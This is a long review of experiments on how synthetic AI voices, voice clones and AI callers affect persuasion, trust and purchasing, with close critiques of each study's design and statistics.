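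The experiments also do not show that changes in attitude lead to action. In the first intonation experiment, the interaction appeared in people's attitudes towards the junk food tax but not in their stated willingness to vote for it or collect signatures. It did appear in those intentions in Experiment 3, where 75 per cent of the sentences had altered endings. Van Zant and Berger's experiment on choice comes closest to measuring behaviour.

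The research on elaboration also comes largely from one group. Guyer, Fabrigar and Vaughan-Johnston all worked on the 2019 experiments and the later studies of speed, as well as the studies of intonation. Smith and Shaffer provide independent evidence that speed affects scrutiny, and Van Zant and Berger provide independent evidence that confident voices persuade. Other researchers still need to replicate the finding that a confident voice biases careful listeners' thoughts, preferably using strong and weak arguments and an unaltered voice for comparison.

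## Voice assistants recommending products: tone, age and gender in one experiment

Synthetic speech makes it practical to vary a speaker's apparent age, gender and tone in one study, because an experimenter can have the same sentence read in different voices without hiring speakers. In *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied all three in the voice of an assistant reading product reviews.

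The experiment's 335 American participants took part online. They imagined that they were shopping for household goods such as hand soap and had asked a voice assistant, software like Alexa or Siri that answers aloud, for customers' reviews. Each participant heard reviews of six products, all in the same type of voice. The reviews were 26 to 35 words long and lasted 12 to 17 seconds. After each one, participants rated their agreement with "I am likely to purchase this product". At the end, they rated how "compelling" and "convincing" the voice was. The average of these two ratings was the study's measure of perceived persuasiveness, which is a listener's opinion of how convincing a voice or message is. That opinion may differ from the actual effect of the voice or message on attitudes.

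The voices were male or female and sounded either 20 to 30 or 40 to 50 years old. About half the participants heard positive reviews, in either a positive tone (happy, excited or cheerful) or a neutral one. The rest heard negative reviews, in either a negative tone (sad or frustrated) or a neutral one. This gave 16 groups of about 21 people. A persuasive negative review should discourage people from buying, so Pias and colleagues reversed the purchase ratings for negative reviews. A higher score therefore always meant following the review.

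### Which voices did better

Pias and colleagues expected both positive (cheerful) and negative (sad or frustrated) voices to seem more persuasive than neutral ones. Instead, participants rated negative voices well below positive and neutral ones. For positive reviews, cheerful and neutral voices did about equally well.

The largest reported difference, between positive and negative tones, is hard to interpret because the words differed too. Cheerful voices read only good reviews, and frustrated voices read only bad ones. The words are the same only in comparisons with a neutral voice reading the same kind of review. Even these comparisons don't isolate tone, because the negative voices spoke more slowly than the neutral ones in three of the four combinations of age and gender, and slow speech can make a speaker sound less confident whatever their mood.

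In pairwise comparisons corrected for the number of comparisons made, middle-aged male voices and younger female voices were both significantly more persuasive than middle-aged female voices, by 0.4 and 0.38 of a standard deviation respectively. Younger male voices did not differ significantly from any of the others, although the paper's summary states that they were less persuasive than middle-aged male and younger female voices.

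There is weaker evidence that the younger male voices did worse than the best two. In the main statistical model, which does not make this correction, they did significantly worse, by roughly 0.3 of a standard deviation. With about 84 people for each combination of age and gender, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.43, and a lower chance after correction, so it could easily have missed a difference of 0.3. The safer conclusion is that the middle-aged female voices did worse than two of the other three types.

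### Age made from pitch and speed

Pias and colleagues changed the pitch and speed of the voices to make them sound younger or older. They originally included voices meant to sound 60 to 70, but dropped them because listeners in pilot studies had trouble judging their age. The experiment therefore compares voices that sound roughly 25 with voices that sound roughly 45, and does not test the elderly voices that might evoke the strongest stereotypes about experience or frailty. A separate group of 78 people checked the remaining voices by choosing between the two age brackets. With only two options, most of them could have chosen the same bracket as the closer match even if the voice didn't sound much like a person of that age.

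The table gives the pitch and speed of the four voice types, with speed in the study's own units. The last column shows how much each voice changed purchase scores through its perceived persuasiveness, compared with a younger male voice. These effects are sums of coefficients from the paper's model.

| Voice | Pitch, neutral tone (Hz) | Speed, neutral tone | Pitch, positive tone (Hz) | Effect on purchase score through persuasiveness |
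|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger male | 121.5 | 6.5 | 204.7 | 0 |
| Middle-aged male | 129.0 | 5.4 | 155.0 | +0.12 |
| Younger female | 209.7 | 6.4 | 258.2 | +0.11 |
| Middle-aged female | 182.7 | 5.6 | 247.8 | −0.04 |

Pias and colleagues attribute the success of the middle-aged male voices to their low, steady pitch, which participants associated with confidence and experience. But in a neutral tone, these voices were slightly higher in pitch than the younger male voices. They were much lower only in a positive tone, where the younger male voice rose to 205 hertz, close to the pitch of the younger female voice in a neutral tone. Some listeners may have rated the younger male voices less favorably because the cheerful version sounded odd for a man.

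Pitch does not explain the results for women either. The middle-aged female voices were lower in pitch than the younger ones and did worse. They were also slower, which might have hurt them, but the middle-aged male voices were slower than the younger male voices and did at least as well. Listeners may apply different age stereotypes to men and women, which would explain both results.

The results may also come from quirks of the particular voices. The experiment used 96 clips, one for each combination of voice type, review type and product, so each combination of age and gender depends on a handful of synthetic voices. If the middle-aged female voice happened to sound dull or artificial, the results would look the same. Isolating the effect of age would require several voices of each type, with younger and older voices matched on pitch, speed and how confident listeners find them.

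### From "convincing" to buying

To connect the voices to buying, Pias and colleagues used mediation analysis. This divides a voice's effect on purchase scores into an indirect effect, which passes through perceived persuasiveness, and a direct effect, which is whatever remains:

total effect = direct effect + (*a* × *b*)

Here *a* is the voice's effect on perceived persuasiveness, and *b* is the change in purchase score associated with a one-point difference in perceived persuasiveness. The middle-aged male voices scored 0.67 points higher on persuasiveness than the middle-aged female voices, and the table implies an indirect effect of 0.16. Dividing 0.16 by 0.67 gives a *b* of about 0.24, so most of the advantage in ratings does not carry over to stated intentions to buy.

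The combination of the voice's age and gender had a significant indirect effect on purchase decisions, through perceived persuasiveness, but no significant direct effect. Pias and colleagues call this full mediation, meaning that perceived persuasiveness accounts for the whole effect. This claim is too strong, because a non-significant direct effect may still be large enough to matter. It could also offset the indirect effect, and a company choosing a voice would care about the total effect.

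The indirect effect is also less certain than it looks. As in the detergent experiment, the researchers randomised only the voice, so *b* is only a correlation between two answers from the same people. Someone who rates generously will score high on both. Participants also rated the voice after making all six purchase judgements, so some may have called it convincing because they had just said they would buy the products.

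The researchers also chose the mediator. In *Building Trust Through Voice*, Pias, Freel and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from the same 335 people, using the attractiveness of the voice as the mediator and trust in the assistant as the outcome. Positive and neutral voices again earned more trust than negative ones, and the effect was again mediated, this time by attractiveness. Neither age nor gender significantly affected trust. Listeners may like some voices more and rate them higher on everything, in which case ratings of persuasiveness and attractiveness measure much the same opinion.

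Some evidence suggests that perceived persuasiveness influences people's decisions and doesn't only reflect them. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* modelled two sets of survey data on fear appeals, which are messages designed to frighten people. It found more support for perceived effectiveness causing actual persuasion than for the reverse. Pias and colleagues assume the same order, and this result makes their assumption more plausible. But the data covered only fear appeals, and statistical models of survey answers cannot replace an experiment.

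Even a real link between how persuasive people find a voice and how likely they say they are to buy would not show that the highest-rated voice sells the most. Suppose three people hear voice A. They rate its persuasiveness at 4, 5 and 6, and their likelihood of buying at 3, 4 and 5. Three others hear voice B and rate its persuasiveness at 3, 4 and 5, and their likelihood of buying at 4, 5 and 6. Across all six people, higher persuasiveness goes with a higher likelihood of buying (a correlation of 0.45). Yet voice A has the higher average persuasiveness rating, by one point, even though its listeners are less likely to buy, also by one point on average. To find out whether ratings identify the better voice, researchers have to compare average persuasiveness with average likelihood of buying across many voices.

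Stated intentions are a better guide. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compared 22 kinds of message variation across 317 studies and found that their relative effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour were very similar. The purchase question is therefore the more useful of the two measures here, although the soap purchase was imaginary and participants spent no money. Field experiments, such as those in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025), test voices on real customers.

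### Authoritative voices in Mandarin

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, studied synthetic female voices in Mandarin as a possible deceptive design pattern, an interface feature that steers people towards what its designer wants. They recorded the choices that 36 participants (average age 22.6) made on a simulated website. Each participant heard a neutral voice and several others, including authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent and uncertain ones. Most styles came in a normal and an exaggerated version. In one task participants shopped, and in another they looked for answers to factual questions while the voice promoted a false answer.

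When shopping, participants selected the promoted product 2.9 per cent of the time with the neutral voice, 35.3 per cent with the authoritative voice and 61.7 per cent with an exaggerated version of the authoritative voice. When answering questions, they selected the promoted answer 22.7 per cent of the time with the neutral voice and 77.3 per cent with the authoritative voice, and exaggerating the authoritative voice had no further effect. These effects are much larger than any that Pias and colleagues found, and much larger than the fractions of a point that confident human voices added in earlier experiments.

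The paper's headline figure, an increase of 2,027.6 per cent, comes from the shopping task. It is so large mainly because the starting point was only 2.9 per cent. The increase of 59 percentage points is more informative, but the voice may not account for all of it. Zhang and colleagues adjusted some of the wording to suit the voices, which may also have made the words more persuasive. In the question task, people who heard the neutral voice selected the promoted answer between 22.7 and 34.8 per cent of the time, depending on which style it was being compared with. Differences in the material probably explain some of that variation.

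Contrast between the voices may also have contributed. The special voices delivered the promoted statements, so if a neutral voice read the alternatives, the promoted option would have stood out for that reason alone. To rule this out, an experiment would need to give an unpromoted option an equally distinctive voice.

The style names also don't reliably describe how the voices sounded. Zhang and colleagues designed the friendly voice to be pitched higher than usual and the authoritative voice lower. In the recordings, however, the normal friendly voice averaged 225 hertz, below both the authoritative voice (238) and the neutral one (248). Participants identified the authoritative style correctly only two-thirds of the time, less often than any other style. So it is not clear that they chose the promoted product because the voice sounded authoritative.

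No voice style worked in every setting. For shopping, the normal emotional voice raised intentions to buy from 3.12 to 3.76 on a seven-point scale, but exaggerating it removed most of the gain. Friendly and urgent voices increased intentions to buy but reduced trust in factual answers. One participant felt the friendly voice did not take the subject seriously. A voice's effect on shopping is therefore weak evidence of how it would affect belief in a claim about health or politics.

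Participants' stated preferences did not always match their choices. In interviews about the shopping task, nine participants wanted a lively, warm voice, and one asked for a voice that was not too authoritative. Yet the authoritative voice had one of the strongest effects on what participants chose. The sample was 36 young people recruited through acquaintances, so this is only suggestive, but it is a reason to measure choices as well as opinions about voices.

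### Did tone work because people thought little?

Pias and colleagues use the elaboration likelihood model (ELM) to explain why tone mattered. They argue that vocal tone is a superficial cue, so its influence may mean that participants were unmotivated or unable to think about the reviews. But the ELM does not support this inference, because a voice can also sway people who listen carefully, as it did in the detergent experiment.

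Pias and colleagues did not vary argument quality or elaboration, so they could not test whether participants gave the products little thought. Their positive and negative reviews supported opposite conclusions, rather than giving better or worse reasons for the same one. Participants also did not list their thoughts about the products.

It is unclear how carefully participants thought about the reviews. The purchases were imaginary, so participants had little reason to care, and a 30-word review contains few arguments to consider. But the voices spoke only about two words a second, so most people could probably follow them. Purchase ratings for the six products were extremely consistent (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.96, equivalent to an average correlation of about 0.8 between products). This might be because participants hardly considered the individual reviews, but it could also be entirely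 because each person heard either only positive or only negative reviews.

Participants' comments suggest that tone had several roles. One found it hard to concentrate when the voice sounded sad, which would reduce scrutiny. Another thought the neutral voice made the assistant seem unbiased, and could have used that impression either as a shortcut or as a reason to interpret the review more favourably. A third suspected a sales pitch when the voice was enthusiastic. Pias and colleagues also connect the preference for a neutral tone with the central route, since some participants said that tone let them focus on the facts. They therefore use the ELM to explain the appeal of both emotional and neutral voices, and without a measure of elaboration the data cannot contradict either explanation.

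### Several AI narrators

Experiments that changed the number of synthetic voices did vary how much people could think about the message. *More Voices Persuade* (Chang, Mukherjee and Chattopadhyay, 2023) proposed that each change of narrator draws attention back to the message. The researchers first found that Kickstarter campaigns with more voices in their videos tended to do better, especially when the speech was slow enough to follow easily. Such campaigns may differ in many other ways, so the researchers then ran experiments.

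In one of these, people watched a video about a wireless charger. The script was read either by one synthetic voice or by five that each read successive parts, and the researchers rotated the voices so that no single voice could explain any difference between the two versions. Some participants had to remember a two-digit number while watching, and others a ten-digit number, which left them less able to think about the video. All participants then stated the most they would pay for the charger.

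In *The Persuasive Design of AI-synthesized Voices*, Chang and Mukherjee (2023) again used a charger video, but asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how likely they were to buy the charger. Before the video, they told half the participants to listen carefully to the voice-over and think about it.

| Listening condition | Measure | One voice | Five voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering ten digits | Price | $44.81 | $43.40 |
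| Remembering two digits | Price | $44.18 | $47.98 |
| No instruction to attend | Likelihood of buying | 4.42 | 4.89 |
| Told to attend | Likelihood of buying | 5.17 | 4.50 |

Five voices raised the price people would pay by $3.80 when they had to remember two digits, but made no significant difference when they had to remember ten. If the extra voices were just a simple cue, they should have worked at least as well on the distracted group, so they probably affected people's thoughts about the product. A further experiment by Chang and colleagues, with a heated mug, supports this. Five voices raised the likelihood of buying from 3.57 to 4.17, and the favourable share of people's favourable and unfavourable thoughts about the mug rose from 47 to 60 per cent.

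The researchers conclude that extra voices persuade through the central route by increasing attention to the message. This is plausible, but neither paper tested a weak case for the product, so the extra voices may instead have made people interpret a good case more favourably. The evidence for the effect itself is moderate (*p* = .027 for the interaction with distraction and .031 for the mug), although Chang and colleagues repeated the charger result with 72 students.

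The bottom row of the table shows that more voices are not always better. Among people told to pay attention, five voices made buying less likely and thoughts less favourable. Chang and Mukherjee argue that these people were already paying attention, so the changes of voice only made the message harder to process. In a separate experiment, people told to listen carefully found five voices harder to understand than one, but both groups found the message easy, with average difficulty scores of 2.05 for five voices and 1.62 for one on a seven-point scale. The instruction told people to focus on the voice-over, so it may instead have made them notice the changes of narrator and find them strange or irritating.

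Familiarity with the product made a similar difference. In another experiment with the mug, five voices made people who knew almost nothing about such products more likely to buy it, and made people who knew them well less likely to buy it. If the familiar group was already attending to the message, as Chang and Mukherjee assume, this fits the result for people told to listen. But the experiment did not randomise familiarity, and people who know a product well also differ from others in what they know and want.

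## Sales calls by AI and voices matched to the listener

Extra narrators made some listeners more likely to buy and others less likely. Jia and colleagues found that single voices also work better with some customers than with others. In their five randomised field experiments, chatbots made 123,946 calls to customers in voices that differed in tone, apparent age and gender, and no voice was best everywhere. They conclude that companies should match voices to customers and situations instead of looking for one that people generally prefer.

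The experiments also varied whether the chatbot made statements, asked questions or used rhetorical phrasing.

| Feature | What it changes | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Sound | Gentle and stern tones beat a flirtatious one |
| Apparent age | Sound | No overall effect |
| Gender | Sound | Mattered only in combination with tone |
| Statement, question or rhetorical phrasing | Words, and usually intonation | Statements beat both alternatives |

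The advantage of statements over questions is not evidence that a voice persuades, because only tone, age and gender are delivery cues. "You can keep your current price" and "Would you like to keep your current price?" differ in content, and the question invites a "no". Questions also tend to end on a rising pitch, which made speakers sound less confident in the intonation experiments. To find out how much of the advantage comes from sound, a researcher would have to compare the question with the same statement spoken with rising and falling endings.

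The gentle and stern voices both did better than the flirtatious one, even though they are nearly opposites, so neither warmth nor firmness alone explains how customers responded. A flirtatious tone may just have seemed out of place in a business call.

The result for gender shows how an average can hide an effect. Suppose female voices succeed in 11 per cent of gentle calls and 9 per cent of stern ones, while male voices succeed in 9 per cent of gentle calls and 11 per cent of stern ones. Each gender then succeeds in 10 per cent of calls overall, even though changing the gender would change the success rate in either tone. Age, which had no overall effect, could follow a similar pattern.

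With so many calls, the experiments can also detect very small differences between voices. The five experiments averaged about 24,800 calls each. An experiment of that size comparing two voices would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 1.1 percentage points in success rate, if a tenth of calls succeeded. That difference might be worth a lot to a company that makes millions of calls, but it would hardly help a psychologist predict how any one customer will respond.

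### Differences between groups of customers

Voice effects also varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the level of the city and whether the call came on a weekday or at the weekend. Such differences are harder to establish than overall effects. In the example above, the experiment could reliably detect a difference in a voice's effect between two halves of the customers only if it was at least about 2.1 points, twice the smallest overall effect it could detect.

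Four features of the call and four of the customer or setting give 16 possible interactions. If none were real and the tests were independent, there would still be a 56 per cent chance that at least one would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Splitting combinations of gender and tone by customer adds more interactions. A simple correction for 16 tests would require *p* values below about .003. Better still, a researcher can write down a pattern found in one experiment and test it in the next.

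Jia and colleagues use adaptive structuration theory, which holds that a technology's effects depend on how well it fits the user, the task and the surroundings. The theory predicts that effects will vary, but it offers limited protection against chance findings because, as with the ELM, a researcher could fit almost any pattern to it afterwards.

Debt collection suggests how large the differences might be. In *Does Bot Gender Matter?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues analysed 5,136 calls that AI voicebots in China made to credit card customers one or two days after a missed payment. Within each of six lines of business, male and female voices used the same script. A female voice raised the odds of a promise to repay by 28.3 per cent, which corresponds to roughly 54 per cent of customers promising instead of 48. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase in odds is about 7 to 54 per cent.

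The effect seemed to depend heavily on the customer and the day. The figures below combine coefficients from the paper's model.

| Customer and day | Change in the odds of a promise with a female voice |
|---|---|
| Cooperative woman, weekend | −28% |
| Cooperative man, weekend | +4% |
| Cooperative woman, weekday | +13% |
| Cooperative man, weekday | +62% |
| Uncooperative man, weekday | +169% |

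Guo and colleagues attribute this to tension, arguing that people associate female voices with warmth, which helps most when a call starts badly. But the three interactions behind the table have *p* values of about .04, .05 and .04, and none would remain significant after correcting for testing all three. The negative figure in the top row could easily be due to chance. The researchers also classified customers as uncooperative from their first responses, after the voicebot had introduced itself, so its voice may have affected which customers were put in that group.

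The comparison was not randomised either. Designers and client companies chose the voices, and they may have used female voices at times when customers were easier to persuade for other reasons. Guo and colleagues controlled for the line of business, the week and the amount owed, and got mostly similar results when they matched comparable calls. Adding speed, pitch and loudness to the model did not remove the effect. But much of the data came from a few voices, so the difference between "male" and "female" may partly reflect other differences between those particular voices.

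### Why calls and ratings can disagree

Pias and colleagues had participants rate shopping assistants, but these participants had agreed to listen and their purchases were imaginary. People who answer a sales call can hang up within seconds, so a voice may succeed mainly by keeping them on the line. They would also be spending their own money, and nobody asks them whether the caller sounded convincing. A customer might like a gentle voice and still buy nothing, or agree to the caller's request in a stern voice she dislikes just to end the call.

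In a conversation, the choice of voice can also change how much of the argument customers hear, because they may interrupt one voice less than another. In the debt-collection calls, a female voice reduced the odds of near-constant interruption by about 29 per cent, and the odds that the customer used negative words by about 24 per cent. Customers who kept interrupting very rarely promised to repay. But when Guo and colleagues controlled for interruptions and negative words, the coefficient for a female voice fell only from 0.249 to 0.180, so these two measures seem to explain less than half of the effect.

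A field experiment therefore measures the total effect of choosing a voice, including any changes in the conversation that result. A company choosing a voice wants to know this total effect, but a researcher who wants to isolate the effect of the sound still needs a fixed recording. Even real calls may not measure final behaviour. Guo and colleagues, for example, recorded promises to repay rather than payments.

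### Voices that resemble the listener's

Matching a voice to a customer's gender or city is fairly crude. A company with a recording of the customer could instead choose or synthesise a voice that resembles her own. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like others who resemble them, an effect called similarity-attraction.

Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, and her colleagues tested whether this applies to timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and volume. The University of Cincinnati's *UC research* (2026), a news article about their paper in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, describes two sets of real pitches and four experiments. An earlier version appeared in Hyun's 2023 dissertation, *A Threat or a Promise?*

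The dissertation measured timbre with mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. To calculate these, a computer cuts a recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures each slice's energy in a series of frequency bands, spaced roughly according to human hearing. It then compresses the measurements for each slice into a short list of numbers. Averaging these numbers over a recording gives each voice a position in a space with many dimensions, where voices that are closer together have more similar timbre.

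The researchers applied such measures to more than 7,000 pitches from *Shark Tank*, a television show on which entrepreneurs ask investors for money. Entrepreneurs did better with investors whose voices resembled theirs. Vocal similarity may not have caused this, because investors did not choose at random whom to hear, and a shared accent or background could make two people both sound alike and get on well. In the four experiments, participants listened to advertisements and trusted voices more when they resembled their own. In the dissertation's experiments, which used human and AI-simulated recommenders, similarity also made people more likely to accept a recommendation.

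In Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), Hyun says that timbre still mattered after the researchers controlled for gender and pitch. That rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that men prefer men's voices and women prefer women's. But age and accent also affect timbre, and listeners may be responding to those. Giving each participant several randomly chosen voices would help, because the same person would then sound like some speakers and unlike others.

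The team also studied more than 2,000 Kickstarter campaigns. They had no recordings of the potential backers, so they measured how close each speaker's voice was to the average. Campaigns whose speakers sounded closer to average did better. The university's article reports a gain of hundreds of dollars per contributor but calls it a rise in the success rate, which isn't measured in dollars, so the figure is hard to interpret.

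Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025), in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, found something different. Their listeners rated voices similar to their own as more trustworthy and likeable, but average voices had no such advantage. Geometry may explain part of the disagreement. If *L* is a random listener's position, *m* the average position and *s* the speaker's, then

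average of |*L* − *s*|² = average of |*L* − *m*|² + |*m* − *s*|²

Moving the speaker to the average removes only the last term. If the listeners' spread contributes 12 units and the speaker's distance from the average contributes 4, an average voice reduces the total from 16 to 12, whereas a perfect clone reduces it to 0. An average voice is slightly closer to most people but doesn't sound much like any of them. Small preferences could add up across Kickstarter's thousands of backers, but recording quality is another possible explanation. A cheap microphone or background noise makes a voice's coefficients unusual, and may put backers off for reasons unrelated to similarity.

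The Kickstarter effect was weaker for campaigns that the site's staff had endorsed. Hyun infers that similarity matters most when people have little else to judge by. That fits the ELM's account of a simple cue, but an endorsement is also a cue, so the result may only show one cue replacing another. None of this work varied argument quality, so it cannot show whether a similar voice still persuades people who examine the arguments.

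A voice can match a listener's personality as well as their timbre. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (Hackney, Zangari and colleagues, 2026) reviews mixed results on matching personality. In one study, drivers liked and trusted a car's voice assistant more when its personality matched theirs, while in another, matching a virtual counsellor's level of extroversion to the user's made no difference. In the paper's own experiment with 388 people, participants could tell an introverted female voice from an extroverted one but did not consistently do so for male voices, so a system could easily match a trait that the listener doesn't notice.

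### Clones of the listener's own voice

Hyun warns that a voice too much like the listener's own might seem creepy, especially if people learn that a company made it that way on purpose. Many people already dislike hearing themselves on a recording. Her experiments did not test this, because none of the AI voices sounded exactly like the participant.

Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2022), in *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust*, asked participants to phone a number and read out a consent statement, from which software cloned each person's voice within minutes. Participants then played a trust game online against an AI partner. Eyal Zamir's review of the final paper, in the legal journal Jotwell (2024), gives the stakes. A participant could keep $1.25 or hand it over. The partner could then keep everything or roll a die, which gave the participant $3.50 unless it landed on 1. If *p* is the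 chance that the partner rolls, handing over the money is worth *p* × ⅚ × $3.50 on average. That exceeds $1.25 when *p* is above about 0.43, so a voice can change the decision by moving a participant's estimate of *p* past that point.

Before deciding, some participants received a message from their partner, usually a promise to roll. Such a promise contains almost no argument, so the experiment tests the effect of a voice when argument quality can hardly matter. The percentages below follow from the coefficients in the 2022 paper and its overall rate of 75.4 per cent.

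| Message | Participants | Share who handed over the money |
|---|---|---|
| None | 567 | 68% |
| Spoken in a standard male voice | 215 | 79% |
| Written | 109 | 83% |
| Spoken in a clone of the participant's voice | 227 | 86% |

The clone beat the standard voice by about 7 points but did not significantly beat the written message, so it may have offset a drawback of the standard synthetic voice rather than added something that text lacks. The standard voice was also male, and nearly half the participants were women. For them, the clone changed the speaker's gender as well as making the voice more like their own.

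Schanke and colleagues ran a second experiment with 666 people that added randomly chosen voices. They used pitch and three measures of roughness or irregularity to compare each participant's recording with the voice that person heard. Clones were closer to the participant's voice, and people trusted closer voices more. This supports similarity as the explanation, but the researchers did not randomise closeness itself. A random voice will also often be of the other gender, which a clone almost never is. A stricter test would give each person a clone of either their own voice or the voice of another participant of the same gender, so that both groups heard equally artificial voices.

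The final paper, *Digital Lyrebirds*, again found that people trusted a partner more when it spoke in their own voice. The effect grew as the audio became clearer. Over the range of quality that Schanke and colleagues could produce, this is the opposite of what Hyun's warning would suggest. The clones in the 2022 paper came from telephone recordings and sounded somewhat rough, so a near-perfect copy could still unsettle people. Familiar voices can fail in other ways too. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), a study of artificial characters with a known person's cloned voice, people often noticed that the voice sounded artificial or did not suit the character's appearance.

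Telling participants that their partner was an AI did not measurably weaken the effect of the clone. According to UWM's *How AI-powered chatbots can make – or break – consumer trust*, a university article about the research, people trusted their own voice more even after the researchers told them the partner was untrustworthy. But Zamir points out that in the main experiment, the researchers told participants only that their partner was an AI, not that it was imitating them. Knowing about the imitation might well have made them more wary.

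Laboratory and field results on disclosure also clearly disagree. In the 2022 game, about 75 per cent of people trusted the partner whether or not they knew it was an AI. Schanke and colleagues contrast this with an earlier field experiment at a Chinese financial company, in which telling customers that the caller was a bot cut loan renewals by 79.7 per cent. They suggest that the voices in their game sounded artificial enough for participants to guess anyway, and that attitudes may differ between countries. A loan also matters much more than the $1.25 at stake in the game. The laboratory result is therefore weak evidence that a disclosed clone would keep its advantage in a real sales call.

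### What a single fixed voice leaves out

If voices work differently for different people, an experiment with one fixed voice measures that voice's average effect on its listeners. A system that chooses a voice for each person could persuade more people. Suppose customers fall into two equal groups, and voice A persuades 12 per cent of the first group and 8 per cent of the second, while voice B does the reverse. Using either voice for everyone persuades 10 per cent of customers, so a comparison of the two finds no difference. Using the better voice for each group persuades 12 per cent.

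In the trust game, a message in the standard voice raised the share of people who trusted the partner by about 11 percentage points compared with no message, and a message in the listener's own voice raised it by about 18. A test that used only the standard voice would have missed around two-fifths of the larger effect, although with groups of this size the true fraction could be much smaller or larger.

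Companies can also easily overestimate the gain from matching. Suppose a company tries two equally good voices on 24,800 customers, a tenth of whom buy, and then picks the voice with the better results in each of eight customer groups. Chance alone will make the chosen voices' purchase rate look about 0.4 percentage points higher than it is. The company can avoid this by choosing voices based on one set of calls, then measuring their success in a second set where customers are randomly assigned either the matched voice or the best single voice.

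## Political phone calls with male- and female-sounding AI callers

In 2026, the political scientist Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University (BYU) and colleagues at BYU and Purdue University published an experiment in *PNAS* that tested whether an AI caller changes people's political views more effectively with a man's voice or a woman's. About 4,300 American adults took the calls. Overall, the gender of the voice made no meaningful difference.

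### Why human speakers make this hard to study

Busby's team wanted to learn about people as much as about machines. Many studies find women less persuasive than men in politics, although the evidence is mixed. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on the experiment, describes two main explanations for such a gap. A woman's voice may trigger listeners' stereotypes, or women may argue differently from men, for instance by using more tentative language.

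With human speakers, these explanations are hard to separate. If a woman argues for a bigger defence budget and persuades few people, her listeners may have doubted that a woman knew about defence, or she may have hedged too much. Giving a man and a woman the same script doesn't work in a live conversation, because they have to respond to what the other person says. Even trained actors struggle to suppress gendered habits of speech that they aren't aware of.

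Researchers can partly separate argument quality from voice by using written arguments. In a study of written political arguments that hid the writers' gender, women's arguments were more persuasive, so their wording is not an obvious handicap. But Lees, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the findings may apply less to spoken, face-to-face persuasion. Researchers can also change only the speaker's stated gender, as Anderson-Nilsson and Clayton (2021) did for politicians in four policy debates. Their paper, *Gender and policy persuasion*, found that the effects depended on the respondent's party and gender. Combs, Tierney and Alqabandi (2023), in *Perceived gender and political persuasion*, object that most such research tests one explanation while holding the other constant, which leaves out how the two work together.

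The same language model can generate an AI caller's words whether the voice sounds male or female. Busby's team gave every caller the same prompt, so the instructions were identical, though the exact words could vary.

### The calls

The researchers recruited participants through the survey company Verasight in May and June 2025, aiming for a sample that mirrored the adult population. Before the call, participants answered whether government spending on national defence does more harm or good, whether it should rise or fall, and whether it makes democracy stronger. They answered the same three questions about aid to the poor. The researchers combined the three answers on each topic into one attitude score.

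The researchers then grouped people by gender and party and randomised within those groups. Half the participants discussed defence and half discussed aid, with a caller that sounded either male or female. The team used 14 synthetic voices with various accents, according to *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a summary of the study in the Russian newspaper Век. Software transcribed what the participant said, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote a reply, and the synthetic voice spoke it. The caller asked for the participant's view and then gave several arguments for the opposite one. The conversation lasted two or three minutes, and afterwards the researchers measured attitudes again.

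On average, attitudes moved towards the caller's side. Some movement can occur without persuasion, because people who give an unusually extreme answer one day tend to give a milder one the next, which here would count as a move towards the caller. This should affect male and female voices equally, so it does not bias the comparison.

People changed their minds more about defence than about aid, and women tended to change their minds more than men. The researchers randomised the topic but not the participant's gender, so the gender difference is only an association. Women may, for example, have held their original views less firmly. The topic difference comes from just two topics, which differ in many ways besides the gender people associate them with.

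Dolan suggests that gender gaps in influence may depend less on how women sound than on which issues people discuss and who is listening. Suppose a conversation about defence moves people by 6 points and one about aid by 3, whoever is speaking. If 70 per cent of women's political conversations are about aid and 30 per cent are about defence, and the proportions are reversed for men, women will move people by 3.9 points on average and men by 5.1. Women would look less persuasive even though nobody responded differently to their voices. This could explain the gap, but the experiment assigned the topics, so it provides no evidence about which topics men and women choose.

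### What role congruity theory predicts

Role congruity theory holds that people have unspoken expectations about which roles and areas of expertise suit men or women, and that speakers who don't fit these expectations seem less authoritative. In American politics, people tend to see education, health care and aid to the poor as feminine issues, and crime, the economy and defence as masculine ones. The experiment used one feminine issue and one masculine issue.

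The theory is less clear about whether the caller's gender has to fit the topic or the position. A female caller might be at a disadvantage whenever she discusses defence, or only when she argues for something that people associate with men. If listeners associate higher defence spending and lower aid with men, the two versions lead to different predictions for half the calls.

| The caller argues for | Does a female voice fit the topic? | Does a female voice fit the position? |
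|---|---|---|
| More defence spending | No | No |
| Less defence spending | No | Yes |
| More aid to the poor | Yes | Yes |
| Less aid to the poor | Yes | No |

For a male voice, every answer is the reverse.

The ELM doesn't predict which voice should do better on which issue. It predicts that stereotypes, such as one about women and defence, have their most direct effect on people who are barely thinking about the arguments. It also allows for a mismatch between the speaker's gender and the issue to help. If a woman arguing for a bigger army surprises people into listening more closely, she will benefit from having good arguments, whereas role congruity theory predicts only that she will lose authority.

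Busby's experiment could test role congruity theory because it varied topic and voice together, but it could not test the ELM without also varying argument quality or how much people could think. Being asked for an opinion and then hearing arguments against it probably made most participants think at least a little, which would reduce the influence of a simple cue such as voice. But this explanation was made after the fact, and the ELM could have explained a large voice effect just as easily.

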